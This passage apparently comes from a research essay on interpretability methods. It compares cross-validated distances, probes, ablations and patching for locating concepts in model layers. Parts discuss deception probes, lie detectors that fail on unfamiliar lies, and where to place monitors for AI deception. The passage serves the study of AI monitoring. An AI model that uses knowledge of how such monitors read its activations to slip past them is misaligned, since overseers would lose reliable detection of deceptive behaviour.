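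These scores measure detection, and the experiment has no correct layer to compare them with. The fine-tuning specified the answers but not which layers would produce them. Early layers might detect the name, middle layers select the rule, and later layers apply it. Restricting training to one layer would show where the weights changed, but the model might still detect the name in an earlier layer and apply the rule in a later one.

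Researchers who plant a mechanism in a network, rather than just a behaviour, can know where it is. Liu and Chen, for instance, knew exactly which units made up their hidden pathways. Researchers could test layer profiles in a similar way by planting a variable that one layer writes and another reads, along with unrelated high-variance directions that would distort the results of some measures.

### What neuroscientists learned from noisy recordings

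Neuroscientists have long faced the same choice when comparing patterns of brain activity. According to slides from MRC CBU (2014), a brain research unit in Cambridge, Euclidean distance is unaffected by shifts in the baseline, while correlation distance is unaffected by differences in scale. Correlation distance is one minus the correlation between two patterns, which equals their cosine distance after each pattern's own average is subtracted.

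Researchers had no known correct answer to check the measures against, so they compared them by reliability, meaning whether a measure gives similar results on separate recordings of the same person. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared classification accuracy with Euclidean, Mahalanobis and correlation distances. Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy (2018), in *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG*, made a similar comparison for magnetic recordings of brain activity. Both studies supported whitening the data with the noise covariance, which improved reliability within a person.

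No measure was best for every dataset. *Measures of Neural Similarity* compared many measures with correlation in two brain-imaging studies. In one, Euclidean distance did much better than correlation and Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse. In the other, Mahalanobis distance was among the few measures that beat correlation.

The most useful product of this work is the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. Ordinary distances are biased upwards, because noise moves the class averages apart and squaring prevents these errors from cancelling. If d is the number of dimensions, n₀ and n₁ are the class sizes and the covariance is known, the expected squared distance is:

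D² + d(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

With 4,096 dimensions and 300 examples per class, two identical classes would have an expected squared distance of 27.3, so they would appear to be about 5.2 standard deviations apart. For squared Euclidean distance, the bias is the total within-class variance times (1/n₀ + 1/n₁). This bias can change from layer to layer with the variance, which can shift the layer where the distance peaks.

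Cross-validation removes the bias by estimating the mean difference twice, from separate parts A and B of the data:

D²_cv = Δ_A·Σ⁻¹Δ_B

The errors in Δ_A and Δ_B are independent, so the product of the errors averages zero. If the classes are identical, the result is negative about as often as positive. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* emphasises this meaningful zero point. In the example with 300 examples per class, splitting each class in half gives an average of zero with a standard deviation of about 0.85, instead of a false value of 27.3. The method still needs a good estimate of Σ, which is difficult to get with fewer examples than dimensions.

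Cross-validated distance could help compare layers when probes are too accurate to rank them. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* reports a similar problem in brain imaging. A classifier identified finger movements almost perfectly, so the researchers also measured cross-validated distance, which could still vary. Deception probes with AUROCs near 1 at ten or more layers would be an obvious place to try it.

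Cross-validated Mahalanobis distance doesn't replace a probe in every case. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* explains that this distance responds only to differences between averages, while classification accuracy can also reflect differences in variance. The distance would therefore miss the difference between a tight cluster and a ring around it.

Language models also differ from brains in what counts as noise. A brain responds slightly differently each time a person sees the same picture, but a model normally computes the same activation each time it processes the same text. The "noise" in a contrast set is variation between texts, some of it meaningful. Parts A and B should therefore contain different texts, preferably from different sources. Cross-validation protects against random error but not against a confound present in both parts. For example, if every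 harmful request in both parts begins with "How to", the cross-validated distance will reliably measure the effect of that phrase.

### Letting interventions decide

One view is that when measures conflict, interventions should always decide between them, because only interventions test whether the model uses a concept. The invented layer C supports this view, since changing its readout changed the concept's effect without changing any distance or probe score.

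Different interventions can give opposite answers, which is the main difficulty in using them to decide between measures. Jiang removed a probe's direction from a layer and trained a new probe on what remained. In every case checked, the new probe recovered the original accuracy. This can happen if, for example, an activation holds the same value twice, as (y, y), because removing the first copy leaves the second intact. The model's performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, but the ablation hasn't removed the concept in either case.

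Jiang then removed one probe direction after another, until no linear probe did better than chance or the procedure reached its limit. The experiment covered five architectures and three tasks. On two of the tasks (tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, and combining permutations), removing one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the subspace spanned by all the directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. Removing one direction would suggest that the models hardly needed the information, while removing the whole subspace would suggest that they depended on it. The comparison was less clear on the third task, bracket depth, because removing random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy above chance by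 31% to 64%.

The layer where ablation does the most damage may also depend on the type of ablation. When Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M on bracket depth, the probe did best at layer 11, while removing a single direction did the most damage at layer 7. That damage averaged 30 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 19 across four training runs. Jiang didn't repeat the larger ablation at every layer, so it isn't clear whether its damage would also peak at layer 7.

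Learned patches can instead exaggerate a concept's effect. At layer C, the mean difference is (0, 2) and the original readout is (0.5, 0), so patching the whole difference has no effect on the output. If a researcher patches only the component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the output rises by 0.5, because the component has length 1.41 and the readout's weight along that diagonal is 0.35. The component along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), lowers the output by 0.5, so the two cancel in the full patch. A method that searches for the largest effect would choose the first diagonal and make layer C look important.

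Tanyel and Ayvaz found this pattern in language models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one DAS direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as patching the whole activation. Across 14 models, changing only the training objective, from producing the largest effect to matching the full input's effect, removed most of the excess. They also examined 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where patching the whole activation had no clear effect. DAS had a clear effect at 4,300 of them, although most of these effects were small.

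Defenders of interventions can reply that better controls solve these problems. Researchers can retrain a probe after an ablation to check whether the information is gone, and compare a learned patch with a whole-activation patch at the same place. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also calls for controls specific to the variable, since changing an unrelated feature could produce the same output. Whole-activation patching can reveal an exaggerated effect, but not which concept caused it.

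With these controls, intervention evidence should take priority for claims about what information a model uses. Researchers need not rely on it when choosing where to place a monitor, because a monitor can work well with information that the model never uses.

### Choosing a measure by its intended use

A second position is that the purpose should determine the evidence. Someone building a monitor would choose the layer with the best detection on held-out data at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour would choose the layer where an intervention has the largest effect for a fixed level of side effects. These purposes need separate tests, since the least-squares probe was the best decoder but was useless for steering.

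In their work on PSI, Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on science questions in Gemma-2-2B, using either the correct answers or the model's own answer probabilities as targets. Training on correct answers gave a slightly higher benchmark score, 71.5% against 70.0%. But when they patched in the subspace from a question that the model had answered wrongly, the wrong answer transferred more often if the subspace had been trained on the model's own probabilities, in 85.9% of cases against 72.1%. That subspace is better for studying what the model believes, though slightly worse for producing correct answers.

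They also tested control by asking the model to answer as if a chosen option were correct. Control succeeded in 94.8% of cases with a subspace trained both to locate and to control the variable. The same kind of controller succeeded in 81.7% of cases with a subspace from DAS and 83.9% with one from principal components, so training a subspace only to locate the variable gave no advantage over principal components for controlling it.

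However, a good score for one purpose may not carry over to new conditions, as with the lie detectors that failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie. An auditor looking for an unknown form of deception may have no labelled examples from which to calculate a score.

The reply is that the test should include expected changes, such as new topics, formats and kinds of deception. This works for foreseeable changes and is better than choosing a layer by its score on the training distribution, but it can't cover a kind of deception that nobody has thought to test. Evidence about mechanism might help there, because a signal that the model's deception depends on should be less likely to disappear than one that merely accompanies deception. That remains a hypothesis, and testing it would require building monitors on both kinds of signal and comparing how well they transfer.

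The intended use is the most practical guide for choosing a layer, but choosing a layer this way doesn't support the broader claim that the concept is located there.

### Requiring several measures to agree

A more cautious approach is to claim that a concept sits at a particular location only when several measures agree. Tiwari and colleagues offer some support for this at the level of features. Ablating features that both the probe and the model's gradients identified as important changed the model's answers much more often than ablating features that only the probe relied on. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

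But similar measures can easily agree. In the depression study, the three raw distances that selected layer 21 all depended on the same activation lengths. Requiring agreement can also rule out a correct account. In the compiled example, a variable was readable from layer 2 to the end but affected the output only until layer 5 used it. Requiring a single common peak would hide this difference, which is the most informative part of the result.

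A better version of the rule would require agreement only between measures that test the same kind of claim but have different weaknesses. Cross-validated distance and a probe tested on reworded texts could both support the claim that a concept is readable at a layer. Whole-activation patching and a subspace ablation with a random control could both support the claim that the network uses the concept there. If the evidence for readability and the evidence for use point to different layers, researchers can report both ranges of layers.

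*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports results from two probes of BAGEL, a model that handles images and text. An unrestricted probe was at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, so it couldn't narrow down where the information is. A probe restricted to one direction was informative at layers 21 to 26, with an accuracy of 72.9%. Interventions there, along one direction or several, didn't have the selective effect the researchers were looking for. The evidence supports the claim that the information is readable along that direction in those layers, but not that the model uses it there.
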